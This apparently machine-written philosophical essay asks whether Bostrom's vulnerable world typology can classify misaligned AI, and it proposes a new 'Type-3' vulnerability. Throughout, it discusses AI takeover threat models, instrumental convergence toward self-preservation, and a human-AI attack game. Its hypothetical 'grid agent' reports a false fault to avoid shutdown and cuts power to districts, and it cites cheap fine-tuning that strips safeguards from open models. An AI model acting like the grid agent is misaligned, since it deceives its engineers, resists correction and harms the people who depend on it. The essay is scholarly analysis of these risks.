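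The argument also depends on safeguards being easy to remove. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues made an open language model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents, spending only a few hundred dollars on further training. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) adds the case of Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and the model did very badly when asked to generate human viruses. But they released the model and its training code, and acknowledged that further training might get round the precaution.

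In both cases outsiders could retrain the model more freely than if a company kept it on its own servers. Nielsen expects that armies, criminals and rival companies will eventually build or adapt their own systems, and that they will have very different ideas of what "safe" means. If so, one careful company's safeguards would protect people only for a while.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that a single superintelligence might become so dominant that no rival could arise. Its goals would then determine what happened to everyone, and aligning it would be the main task after all. In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen replied that alignment is a necessary part of safety, but that companies already have strong reasons to fund it, so extra effort does more good elsewhere. He also suspected that alignment work had brought such a system closer while making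 it less likely to appear at all.

The reply is about where people should put their effort. It doesn't dispute that the outcome in Byrnes's scenario would depend on what the AI wanted.

### AI as a way of drawing balls

On this view, the black balls in Bostrom's urn are chiefly the technologies that AI helps people find, and AI is a way of drawing them faster. Nielsen claims that superintelligence could quickly uncover recipes for ruin that humanity might otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found. Applying Bostrom's urn and types to this view is an inference, though Bostrom's paper offers some support for it. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advises thinking twice before accelerating "enabling technologies", such as DNA synthesis machines, that would directly lead to more dangerous ones. AI would be an unusually broad enabling technology.

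We could then classify each discovery as usual, without needing to know whether the AI that made it was an actor. For example, a home-made pathogen would fall under Type-1, and a cheap but polluting industrial process under Type-2b.

AI could also create a vulnerability by making an existing technology easier to use. Suppose 10,000 specialists know how to make a certain pathogen, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent. If AI guidance lets five million people make the same pathogen, and they are no more malicious than the specialists, the chance rises above 99 per cent, and the pathogen now creates a Type-1 vulnerability.

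In his 2026 essay, Nielsen describes a similar change over a longer period. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering now plausibly lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at far lower cost. He therefore prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether the hypothesis is true or false. In Bostrom's scheme, this change would be a gradual move from Type-2a towards Type-1.

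Nielsen's remarks on human enhancement also suggest that the line between technology and actor matters little to him. Some people hope that humans can keep pace with AI by becoming more intelligent through brain implants or genetic engineering. Nielsen replies that greater intelligence of any kind would give people more access to catastrophic technologies. A person with an enhanced brain, who is plainly an actor, could find the same recipe for ruin as an AI that only answers questions, which is most naturally a technology.

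### Takeover without a new weapon

One reader of the 2025 essay objected that AI systems could kill everyone without inventing anything. Companies might put AI into robots much like today's and give it more and more control over infrastructure. If the systems colluded, they could deprive people of basic needs. The grid agent is a small example, since it only has to turn off what people depend on, without destroying anything. This kind of threat involves no separate recipe for ruin that a terrorist could have used instead.

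The best reply is that Nielsen's argument is about power in general, and control over the world's electricity is a great deal of power. A dictator who commanded the same robots could starve people just as effectively. In the 2026 essay, Nielsen allows for this possibility by describing loss of control as a special case of his broader argument and calling superintelligence itself "a kind of recipe for ruin", which would make the AI the black ball.

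The reader expected this reply and thought it stretched the hypothesis, because the hypothesis usually concerns things people can do with few resources. Recipes for ruin are limited to such things, but Bostrom's hypothesis also covers weapons only a superpower can afford. Nielsen acknowledges in the postscript that his version is more extreme in this respect. He expects the first superintelligence to be extremely expensive, but thinks cheap ones would probably follow.

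However, accepting the reply creates a problem for the typology. We can ignore the AI's goals if it is only the means of discovery, because we are classifying what it discovers, but if the AI is itself the black ball, we have to classify the AI. A cheap superintelligence that a doomsday cult could order to kill everyone would fit Type-1 well. If thousands of well-meaning companies ran the same system and it turned against them, there would be no destructive human to put in the apocalyptic residual. We would have to go back to the companies' reasons for running the system or count the system itself as an actor.

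### Planning from outside the machine

A separate argument supports Nielsen's by holding that an AI could enable a takeover without being an agent itself. Accounts of AI takeover often assume a system that is highly capable, plans how to reach its goals, and understands what power over people would allow it to do, but humans could supply the planning and understanding. For example, an intelligence agency might have an AI that is superb at hacking and persuasion but has no aims of its own. Officers could choose its targets, decide when it should act or hide, and protect it from discovery. Together, the officers and the AI might permanently subjugate most of humanity.

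Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States developed to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked in this way on a much smaller scale. The program had no goals, and people spent years planning its use. If AI's other abilities grow faster than its ability to plan, a human-directed catastrophe could come well before an AI-directed one.

One might object that the officers and the AI together still make up an agent, so catastrophe still requires agency and the argument has only divided it between them. Defenders of the argument reply that where the planning takes place still matters in practice. People who direct an AI leave a trail of communications that investigators can look for, and one person can direct only a limited number of systems at once. An AI that planned for itself would have neither weakness. This reply is a problem for the view that independence hardly matters, because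 it gives two reasons why an independent system might be harder to stop.

The intelligence agency case is easy to classify as Type-2a, with AI as the weapon. The argument shows that AI could contribute to devastation without being an agent, but not how to classify devastation by an AI that makes its own plans.

### When it matters who holds the power

Two grid systems could have the same abilities and control the same power stations, but one could have the goal its developers intended while the other aims to keep its index high at any cost. Nielsen could fairly say that both are dangerous, because somebody might steal or misuse the first. But only the second might cut off whole districts without any human wanting it to. Bostrom's hypothesis is about when devastation becomes extremely likely, which depends on both how much destructive power its holders have and what they are inclined to do.

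Nuclear history supports the same point. Nielsen credits two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, with each choosing to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. The Soviet Union also built a system called Dead Hand, which would have launched a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead. In his 2025 essay, Nielsen uses it to show that people have already given a machine the authority to end the world. These cases also show that the same arsenal can be more or less likely to be used depending on who or what makes the decision.

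The classification problem seems to disappear in Nielsen's work partly because he has changed the hypothesis. In 2025 he states it as the claim that a recipe for ruin exists, which is a claim about technology alone. This version leaves out the semi-anarchic default condition, and with it the human motives that make us ask whether an AI counts as an actor. Nielsen discusses doomsday cults and the desire for power only when he explains why a recipe for ruin would be dangerous.

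His argument works best for technologies that would be dangerous in many hands. Once AI has made a deadly pathogen easy to produce, the vulnerability is Type-1 even if every AI system is perfectly obedient, and a misaligned one would only add to the danger. But there might be some weapons that only a superintelligence could build and operate. If its developers would never use such a weapon and nobody else could get hold of it, the risk would come almost entirely from the AI's own goals. Safeguards that stop people from learning the recipe wouldn't help, because the AI would already have it. Nielsen's last hope is that no human will be both willing and able to use a recipe for ruin, and the same would have to be true of AI systems.

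## The view that the AI agent is one more actor

A recipe for ruin is dangerous in the hands of anyone willing to use it. If AI systems could be willing to use one, the obvious change to the typology is to count them among the possible users. Bostrom's definitions refer to "actors", and on this view nothing important in them depends on the actors being human. An AI agent bent on destruction would be part of the apocalyptic residual in a Type-1 vulnerability. An AI agent with the power to devastate civilization and a reason to use it would have the role that a state has in Type-2a.

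Bostrom's account of Type-2a partly supports this view, because its powerful actors are typically states but can include a few especially powerful non-state actors. Nobody seems to have argued in print that AI agents belong among them, so the case for the view has to draw on his definitions and on work about human-AI conflict written for other purposes.

### AI agents in the apocalyptic residual

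Bostrom's argument for the easy-nukes world rests on the law of large numbers. People vary so much in character that, in a large enough group, someone will choose almost any action, however self-defeating.

Suppose a new technology gives 10 million people the means of mass destruction, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to use it. The expected number of attackers is 10. The chance that there are none is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 0.005 per cent.

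Now suppose that 10 million copies of one AI model have the same means. Because the copies come from a single training process, assume that they all share one disposition, with a one-in-a-million chance that it is destructive. The expected number of attackers is still 10, but the actual number is either zero, with a probability of 99.9999 per cent, or all 10 million.

| Who has the means | Expected attackers | Chance of none | If there are any |
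|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million independent people | 10 | 0.005% | Usually between 4 and 17 |
| 10 million copies of one model | 10 | 99.9999% | All 10 million |
| Ten independent models, a million copies each | 10 | 99.999% | Almost always one million |
| 10 million copies that diverge independently | 10 | 0.005% | Usually between 4 and 17 |

The effect on the Type-1 argument depends on how many attackers it takes to devastate civilization. If one release of a pathogen is enough, disaster is almost certain with the independent people but has only a one-in-a-million chance with the copies. If it takes hundreds of attackers, as in the easy-nukes world, ten people destroy about ten cities and civilization survives. At these odds, the chance that even a hundred independent people would attack is negligible, but there is still a one-in-a-million chance that 10 million copies would. A shared disposition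 therefore makes devastation much less likely when one attacker is enough, and more likely when many are needed. The copies don't make it *extremely* likely in either case, and a Type-1 vulnerability requires that.

Adding more copies of a model does not help the argument, because only the number of separate dispositions matters. If each independently trained model has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, ten of them would raise the chance of an attack to only one in 100,000, and it would take about 693,000 to make an attack as likely as not. Bostrom's phrase "effective number of independent actors" fits here, though he uses it about people whom some form of coordination has brought together.

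The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-a-million figure. Bostrom offers it as a plausible guess about people, and there is no particular reason to expect AI models to match it. If each new model had a 1 per cent chance of a destructive disposition, ten independent models would bring the chance of at least one such model to just under 10 per cent, and a hundred would bring it to 63 per cent. A steady stream of new models could then make a destructive one likely, as the size of the human population does in Bostrom's argument. But separately trained models may not be very independent, because companies that use similar data and methods could easily make the same mistake.

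Copies of one model can also diverge after training, because they receive different instructions, accumulate different memories, and may go through further training for different customers. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming destructive in the process, the expected number of attackers is again 10, and the chance of none is again 0.005 per cent. Even identical copies could behave like a varied human population if the model is harmless except in some unusual situation that one copy in a million happens to meet. The danger in that case is that something might put all the copies in that situation on the same day.

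People are not fully independent of one another either. Cults recruit members, and Bostrom notes that after one nuclear attack everybody would have the idea of another in mind. So the difference in independence between people and copies of an AI agent is one of degree, though it is very large.

The difference also affects how much changing motives might help. Bostrom doubts that changing what people want would do much about Type-1 vulnerabilities. We do not know in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could vary over several orders of magnitude. He therefore suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. But when AI agents are copies that share one disposition, halving the chance that that disposition is destructive halves the chance of an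 attack.

The grid agent's motives also make it a poor fit for a group that includes nihilists and doomsday cultists. It does not want to destroy anything, and it goes to great lengths to avoid being switched off.

However, members of the residual are dangerous because they will act even when doing so greatly harms them, and it is unclear what counts as harm to an agent with copies. If the engineers delete one copy of the grid agent and a thousand others go on protecting the stability index, the deleted copy may have lost nothing it cared about. Such an agent could be as hard to deter as a fanatic, even if it has no wish to cause ruin. One could widen the residual to include it by requiring only indifference to punishment and dropping the requirement of unusual values.

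A better response may be to count the copies as one actor. Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if copies of an AI have identical goals and can coordinate, their actions are best described as those of a single decision-maker. Ten million such copies would then be one actor with enormous reach, which belongs under Type-2a in Bostrom's scheme.

### An incentive that suits almost any goal

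Type-2a depends on an incentive that would influence almost any actor in the same position. In the safe-first-strike world, it hardly matters whether a government is communist or capitalist, since either would fear that the other might strike first. To treat a misaligned AI like one of these governments, we need an incentive that would influence it even though we do not know its goals.

Instrumental convergence is supposed to be such an incentive. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described basic "drives" that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system, including drives to improve itself, protect itself, preserve its goals, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chance of reaching their goals, across a wide range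 of goals and situations. He lists self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. For example, an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π could calculate more of them with more computers, and it could not continue if it were shut down.

The argument closely resembles Type-2a because both predict what an actor will do from its position, with very little knowledge of what it ultimately wants. Bostrom's account of Type-2a also covers both reasons a misaligned AI might have for attacking. Besides the fear of a first strike, he imagines a world in which a nuclear assault brings large economic gains, perhaps because new manufacturing technology has made physical resources more valuable. An AI might likewise attack people because they could switch it off, or because they are using land and energy it could use.

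Philosophers have questioned whether instrumental convergence is strong enough for this. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom's statement contains two claims, one about what would be useful to have and one about what an agent is likely to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take a long time and he might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

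To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function that gives each possible world a number, higher for worlds the agent likes better. He then supposes that this function is drawn at random from all such functions, in the sense that we expect each world to satisfy the agent equally well, our uncertainty is symmetric around that expected value, and how much the agent likes some worlds is no evidence of how much it likes the others. Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. For example, if its only choices are to accept or resist a shutdown, it is equally likely to prefer either one.

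When the agent has three or more options, it can be more likely to choose some acts than others. If the numbers in the random draw follow a normal distribution, the agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds that might follow it. An act with only one possible outcome scores 1, and an act that might lead equally to any of four worlds scores 0.5. This bias does not obviously favour self-preservation because, as Gallow remarks, if an AI is novel and disruptive enough, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it.

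Gallow finds two other biases, one towards keeping one's present desires and one towards acts that leave more choices open later. Resisting a shutdown would often leave more choices open, so the second bias may sometimes look like a drive for survival, though he says the two are different. He finds no general bias towards resources, technology or cognitive enhancement, and concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe.

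Even odds would offer little reassurance in a Type-2a situation, since they are far worse than the one in a million that Bostrom finds less alarming among a handful of nuclear powers. If five separately trained AI systems each had an even chance of resisting shutdown, the chance that at least one would resist is about 97 per cent. Gallow also proves that when an agent with random desires chooses among *n* options whose possible consequences are distinct, it will choose any given option with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1), which is 12.5 per cent for four options. This minimum falls below one in a million at 21 options, and resisting shutdown falls far short of devastating civilization. But the Type-2a argument requires less instrumental convergence than Bostrom's claim about the default outcome of superintelligence.

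The assumption of random desires is also doubtful, as Gallow acknowledges. He accepts it for the sake of argument, but thinks it fair to expect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. For the typology, the relevant goals are those that real training tends to produce, and convergence looks much more plausible for some of these than for others. The milk-fetching AI finishes its work in an hour, but the grid agent wants its index to stay high indefinitely, so a shutdown at any time threatens its goal. If companies mostly build agents for long or open-ended work, those agents will more closely resemble a state that always wants security.

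Other critics dispute particular steps. *Superintelligence* treats goal preservation as a convergent means, and Gallow partly agrees, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects it. The paper argues that an agent that gives up a goal is not neglecting the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If this is right, a perfectly rational AI could let engineers retrain it, although it might still resist being switched off. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. It doubts that the existing accounts, which appeal to raising probabilities or to a kind of fit, can support a dangerous form of convergence.

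A different worry is that the incentive may be too weak to lead to catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least modestly about people in other states. An AI might similarly want some power, but not enough to seek human extinction. This comparison fits the view that AI agents are like states, but it weakens the inference from an incentive to a catastrophe. To judge whether an AI would attack, we have to look at what it expects people to do.

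### A game between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, humans and AIs. The AIs they consider have goals that conflict at least partly with human goals, and can reason about what people will do. They are also moderately powerful, meaning that they have some chance of escaping human control but would still face some risk in a conflict.

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. Suppose a company owns a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's goals would overlap by 80 per cent. The first system can foresee that the company has a strong incentive to switch it off or reprogram it, and that the police and courts would back the company if it resisted.

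Each player chooses to attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutdown, retraining or total control, and an AI attack includes anything that might stop people from pursuing their own goals. Both kinds of attack are all-out, because a limited attack would provoke retaliation. An AI that killed only the executive who tried to shut it down would face reprisals from a much larger group of people, and people who disabled a misaligned AI only temporarily should expect it to strike back. Each pair of payoffs lists the AI's first.

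| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The argument depends mainly on the order of the payoffs, which reflects four assumptions: a successful attacker gains what the loser would have used, attacks destroy some of the world's value, attacking is better than having to defend, and mutual attack is more wasteful than an attack by one side. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true of humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

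Salib and Goldstein cite Bostrom's hypothesis when they discuss people who misuse AI, not when they set out the game, so placing the game under Type-2a is an inference, though a natural one. The AI is a powerful actor with an incentive, in a world of weak institutions, to do something devastating. The human side fits the same definition. When a company replaces a misaligned AI, it keeps the benefit, but the AI may retaliate against anyone it expects to take the company's side. Bostrom also places such risk externalities under Type-2a, and this one does not depend on a race between developers.

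The game differs from the safe first strike in that the AI does better by attacking even when it is certain that humans are peaceful. Bostrom's superpowers attack mainly out of fear, and each might leave the other alone if it could be sure of the same treatment. If an unprovoked attack were worth only 2,500 to each side in this game, peace would be stable as long as both expected it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the situation might have this form or be a game of chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies to many conflicts and is the hardest to escape. That difficulty is a good reason to test remedies against it, but it is not evidence that a real AI would face these payoffs.

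The choice between all-out attack and doing nothing is also rather crude, since the grid agent might prefer to hide or bargain for years. Greater ability would make both attacking people and avoiding them easier.

The paper's main purpose is to find laws that would change the incentives. A ban on deleting AI systems might help a little. In the paper's example, people may still make an AI work for them, but the ban leaves the AI with a payoff of 1,500 and humans with 3,500, so the AI gets more from obeying than from rebelling. If the payoff from a lone attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain exists, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it.

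Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. Courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine, but not a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no courts. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. As long as both sides expect to keep trading, they have a reason not to attack.

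The paper leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and says that including it would generally just require more trades. This holds only for a very patient AI. If the AI discounts each successive trade by more than 0.06 per cent, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000 to it. Attacking also remains the best reply to an attack, so trade adds a peaceful equilibrium but does not remove the violent one. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should keep the peace only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to do so. If it is worth 14,000, a 10 per cent chance is enough.

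A superintelligence far stronger than humanity might fall outside the model, since it could have nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from trading with them. It could still fit Type-2a, because the definition requires an incentive but not a rival of similar strength. Bostrom thinks that making even a few powerful actors more peaceful could be very helpful for Type-2a vulnerabilities, and remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries with the attitudes of Finland and Sweden. If an AI is too strong to bargain with, changing what it wants might be the only remedy of this kind left.

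### Whether the motives have to be human

The most direct objection to this view is that Bostrom specified the actors' motives: his semi-anarchic default condition includes a large population with recognizably human motives. Someone who fills the world with AI agents and still calls the theory the vulnerable world hypothesis may have changed it while claiming only to extend it.

Read literally, though, the condition requires only that such a population exist, so it allows for other actors. If a thousand AI agents appear in a world of eight billion people, that world still has a large population with human motives and is still in the default condition. The definition of Type-2a requires that powerful actors face incentives to cause devastation in that condition, but not that they belong to the human population. An AI could qualify without any change to the wording, provided that it is an actor.

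Type-1 has to be read slightly more loosely to include AI agents. Bostrom introduces the apocalyptic residual as part of the human distribution of motives, so an AI agent cannot belong to it on a strict reading. But the residual is dangerous because its members would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly as a result, and an actor need not be human to fit that description. One could reasonably say that Bostrom wrote "human" because he expected to find such actors among humans.

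A strict reading also gives an awkward result if AI agents with alien goals gradually take over nearly every important decision, until human motives have little influence. If actors are those who make such decisions, the world would have left the semi-anarchic default condition, and the hypothesis would not cover the danger it was in. Bostrom does list ensuring that there is no large population with a recognizably human range of motives as one theoretical way to stabilize the world, but he is thinking of changes that would make people more peaceful. A defender of the wider reading can fairly argue that the awkward result is a defect in the wording. Bostrom wanted to describe a world in which nobody can reliably restrain dangerous actors, and replacing the people with machines would not change that.

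States and companies are less helpful as precedents than they seem. Salib and Goldstein call corporations misaligned, goal-seeking, non-human agents, and the law has long given them rights. But people own and run corporations, as they do states, and want money, status and security from them, so the motives of both are recognizably human. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for human approval might have partly human motives too, though most people would not recognize the grid agent's pursuit of a number as a human motive.

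The more serious problem with the wider reading is that Bostrom's evidence comes from human behaviour. His claim that the apocalyptic residual almost certainly exists rests on long experience of what people do, including cults that tried to obtain weapons of mass destruction. His claim that fear would drive states towards a first strike rests on the fact that governments have planned such strikes. Someone who puts AI agents in the same places cannot use those probabilities, and would have to estimate how often training produces a dangerous goal, how similarly the copies of a model behave, and how strongly an AI would resist being stopped. The definitions can include AI agents with little change, but whether devastation is extremely likely then depends on facts about AI systems that cannot be learned from the history of human conflict.

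## The view that the typology needs a new type

Counting AI agents among the actors keeps Bostrom's four types, but it treats something people have built as if it had always existed. Someone who wants a new type would say that this leaves out the most unusual thing about the danger. A misaligned AI agent would introduce both a new ability and a new party with a reason to use it, whereas a bomb gives a new ability to a person who already exists.

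Bostrom begins the abstract of his paper by suggesting that progress might change "people's capabilities or incentives" in ways that destabilize civilization. Type-1 concerns capabilities that spread to too many people, both forms of Type-2 concern incentives, and Type-0 adds accidents. In all of these types, the same people and states exist before and after the invention. A new type would cover inventions that create new actors.

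No published proposal for such a type has been found. Manheim's *The fragile world hypothesis* (2020) does suggest a fifth possibility, but for fragile technological systems rather than AI. The case for an AI type must therefore rest mostly on Bostrom's own definitions.

### Three mismatches

One mismatch is that the motives in the existing types don't depend on the invention, but the grid agent's motive does. In the easy-nukes world, the people who would destroy cities are full of hatred or despair before anybody learns to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Rival governments fear each other before a safe first strike becomes possible, and drivers want to get to work whatever the climate is like. Without the grid agent, nobody would want to leave districts dark for the sake of a high stability index. The company that built the agent wanted a steady electricity supply.

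Other inventions can supply motives too. Bostrom counts ideologies as technologies, and a new doctrine might turn peaceful people into a doomsday cult. Parents also create actors whose motives they did not choose, though few people would call a child a technology. But a doctrine can do harm only through its believers, and both believers and children belong to the human population that the semi-anarchic default condition describes. A misaligned agent would supply a motive and also act on it, without needing believers. Inventions that do both are a narrower category than inventions that supply motives, and they are harder to fit into the typology.

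Intention is another difficulty. Under Types 1 and 2a, somebody means to cause destruction or knowingly risks it, while a Type-0 disaster is inadvertent. The grid agent means to cause its blackouts but no human does, so they fall between the two.

The agent may cause devastation without intending it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outside observers might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, imagines an agent that gathers computing power and money to protect itself. It describes the harm as "a side effect of resource acquisition, not the goal". On that description, the agent looks rather like a driver in the "worse global warming" example, who contributes to warming but intends only to get to work.

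But the grid agent intends more than the driver does. The blackout is part of its plan, because the index would fall if its command failed to cut off the districts. The plan would work just as well if nobody died in the hospitals that lost power. A definition of a new type therefore has to allow for an agent that intends the damaging acts without intending the deaths.

The remaining mismatch is that the danger continues to change after the human decision. Strange matter would convert whatever it touched in the same way regardless of anyone's plans, whereas the grid agent reports a false fault because the engineers have decided to shut it down. Viruses are harder to distinguish from the agent because they evolve resistance to drugs. But a drug favours resistant strains only once people are using it, while an agent that reads the engineers' messages can respond to a plan before they carry it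 out. This foresight distinguishes the agent from a device, but human attackers have it too.

Classifying the disaster by developers' choices means treating the agent's intentions and foresight as details of how a device failed. A classification that counts the agent as another actor can take both seriously, but it gives no role to the fact that people created the agent's motive.

### An outsider made at home

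Bostrom observes that no human civilization seems to have destroyed itself, rather than transformed itself, with its own inventions. In a note he allows for some local exceptions, such as the people of Easter Island, who may have contributed to their own collapse by cutting down their forests. However, he suggests that European advances in ocean travel and military power could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. He also thinks that the technological superiority of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals and Denisovans.

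Bostrom defines a black ball as a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, and his four types cover only dangers of that kind. The typology therefore has no type for conquest by another people.

A misaligned AI would blur this contrast. The civilization it destroyed would have invented it, so it meets the definition of a black ball. Yet the destruction could look more like a conquest, in which a more capable party with different goals takes whatever land and resources it can use. Bostrom does not apply the contrast to AI, but the contrast accounts for much of the appeal of adding a new type. If a misaligned AI is an invention that behaves like an outsider, it would naturally be hard to fit into a typology that sets outsiders aside.

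The Neanderthals are probably the better comparison. Their extinction could have followed from competition with a more capable species for the same food and territory, without anyone intending it. The European case is less similar because it separates the technology, which Bostrom compares to a black ball, from the Europeans, who supply the motives for using it. A misaligned AI would be both the technology and the source of the motives.

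The comparison also leaves out how much control developers have beforehand. A company can test an AI agent, retrain it or decline to build it, so in this respect the danger is still self-inflicted. Indigenous Americans had no such control over European sailors before they set out.

Invaders also have a base somewhere else, while an AI agent would at first depend on the power stations and data centres of the society it threatened. Bollinger and colleagues point out that investigators could initially trace an escaped agent to the laboratory that built it and the training that shaped it. The connection would become harder to establish as the agent acquired its own infrastructure, so the agent would start as an insider and gradually become an outsider. The AI system in their other scenario hardly resembles an invader. A defence ministry gives the system authority over its supply chains, and the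 system drifts away from what commanders want without ever leaving the ministry's computers.

Whether there is an outsider also depends on where one draws the boundary of a civilization. Somebody who treated all of humanity in 1492 as one civilization could describe the conquest of the Americas as a Type-2a disaster, in which a few powerful states had the ability and the incentive to devastate a large part of that civilization. Bostrom draws the boundary more narrowly, so he can call the inventions foreign. AI agents are likewise powerful actors within our civilization if they count as members of it, and something like a foreign power otherwise. The analogy depends on the assumption that they are not members, but provides no independent reason to believe it.

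### A definition in Bostrom's form

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) gave AI its own category in a different typology, one of risks that arise from spreading true information. The categories, as *Types of information hazards* lists them, include systems that malfunction, systems that work as designed but serve a harmful purpose, and an "artificial intelligence hazard", in which the threat comes mainly from a program's "cognitive sophistication" rather than from the machinery it initially controls.

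These categories nearly separate the faulty grid, the saboteur's grid and the misaligned grid agent. The match is imperfect because a program that only obeyed orders could also be cognitively sophisticated. Bostrom also left out the AI entry when he published the vulnerable world hypothesis eight years later.

A new type could follow the form of his four definitions. The wording below is a fresh formulation, not Bostrom's or any other author's:

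> Type-3 vulnerability: There is some technology which, once created, by default becomes an actor that is able and motivated to devastate civilization, whatever the motives of the humans involved.

"Once created" replaces "when it is discovered" in the Type-0 definition, because knowing how to build an agent harms nobody until somebody builds and runs one. "By default" is meant to exclude a technology that very rarely goes wrong, but it doesn't specify whether to judge each training run separately or all of them together. Bostrom's reasoning about Type-1 suggests judging them together.

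The words "able and motivated" make the definition narrower than the "state of vulnerability" in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Society enters that state once an AI system has, or could get for itself, the access and capability that Stix and colleagues compare to a prepared bomb. By that standard, a capable system with harmless goals already makes the world vulnerable, but it would not create a Type-3 vulnerability, which also requires the motive. "Motivated" must also cover an actor that accepts devastation in pursuit of another goal, or the grid agent would not qualify.

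There may be no definite moment at which an AI system "becomes an actor". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how a system might become "an independent or semi-independent causal actor" in terms of its capability, autonomy, external access, persistence and strategic competence, all of which come in degrees. The definition gives no cut-off, and a semi-independent system might be an actor only for some purposes. Bostrom seldom needs a cut-off because his examples of actors are people and states.

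The last clause, about human motives, allows a disaster to belong to two types. If several companies knowingly release a dangerous agent because they fear one another, the case is Type-2a because of the race and Type-3 because of what the agent does. Bostrom accepts some ambiguity of this sort. He says, for example, that "Castle Bravissimo" fits Type-0 only ambiguously. But here the overlap would be routine, because people always have some reason for building an agent.

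One could avoid the overlap by asking two questions about every case instead of adding a type: why people released the technology, and whether it then acted on a goal of its own. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a classification of AI risks that already treats human and machine agency as a separate dimension. A second question fits the three mismatches better than a fifth type would, since the mismatches mostly concern what happens after people have chosen to release the technology.

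### Zero ill-intentioned actors, or one

The best objection to adding a new type comes from Bostrom's note that Type-0 can be seen as the limiting case of Type-1, the one that needs "zero ill-intentioned actors". Easy nukes might require hundreds of ill-intentioned people, a sufficiently deadly pathogen might require one, and strangelets require none. Every disaster requires zero or more such people, so the scale seems to leave no room for a new type.

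The grid agent fits on this scale, but its place depends on whether we count an ill-intentioned machine as one ill-intentioned actor or as none. If we count it as none, and its developers made an honest mistake, the disaster is Type-0. If we count it as one, the disaster seems to belong under Type-1, with the pathogen.

A defender of the new type can reply that the note conflates the number of ill-intentioned people the world must already contain with the number of ill-intentioned actors who take part in the damage. In Bostrom's examples, the two numbers are always the same.

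| Case | Ill-intentioned people needed beforehand | Ill-intentioned actors taking part in the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising strangelets | 0 | 0 |
| A pathogen that kills billions in one release | 1 person or small group | 1 person or small group |
| Easy nukes | Hundreds | Hundreds |
| Misaligned agent, if it is a device | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned agent, if it is an actor | 0 | 1 |

The counts differ only in the bottom row. Recording that case as zero leaves out the actor that reported the false fault, but recording it as one implies that an actor already existed who lacked only the means, as Bostrom's argument for Type-1 assumes.

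It is also debatable whether the grid agent is ill-intentioned. Bollinger and colleagues say that their escaped agent "is not malicious in human terms", and the grid agent also bears no one ill will. A frightened government in the safe-first-strike world need not bear anyone ill will either, and the note's scale does not include Type-2a. One could therefore count the grid agent as an actor but not an ill-intentioned one, which would favour placing it among the powerful actors of Type-2a. The result of the coordination test is just as unclear, since it may change if the agent is one of the "key actors" whose coordination we have to imagine.

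The note therefore makes a new type unnecessary if the agent is a device, at least where responsible developers made an honest mistake. If the agent is an actor, the note does not settle whether a new type is needed, because Bostrom wrote it for cases in which every actor existed before the technology did.

### The fragile world hypothesis

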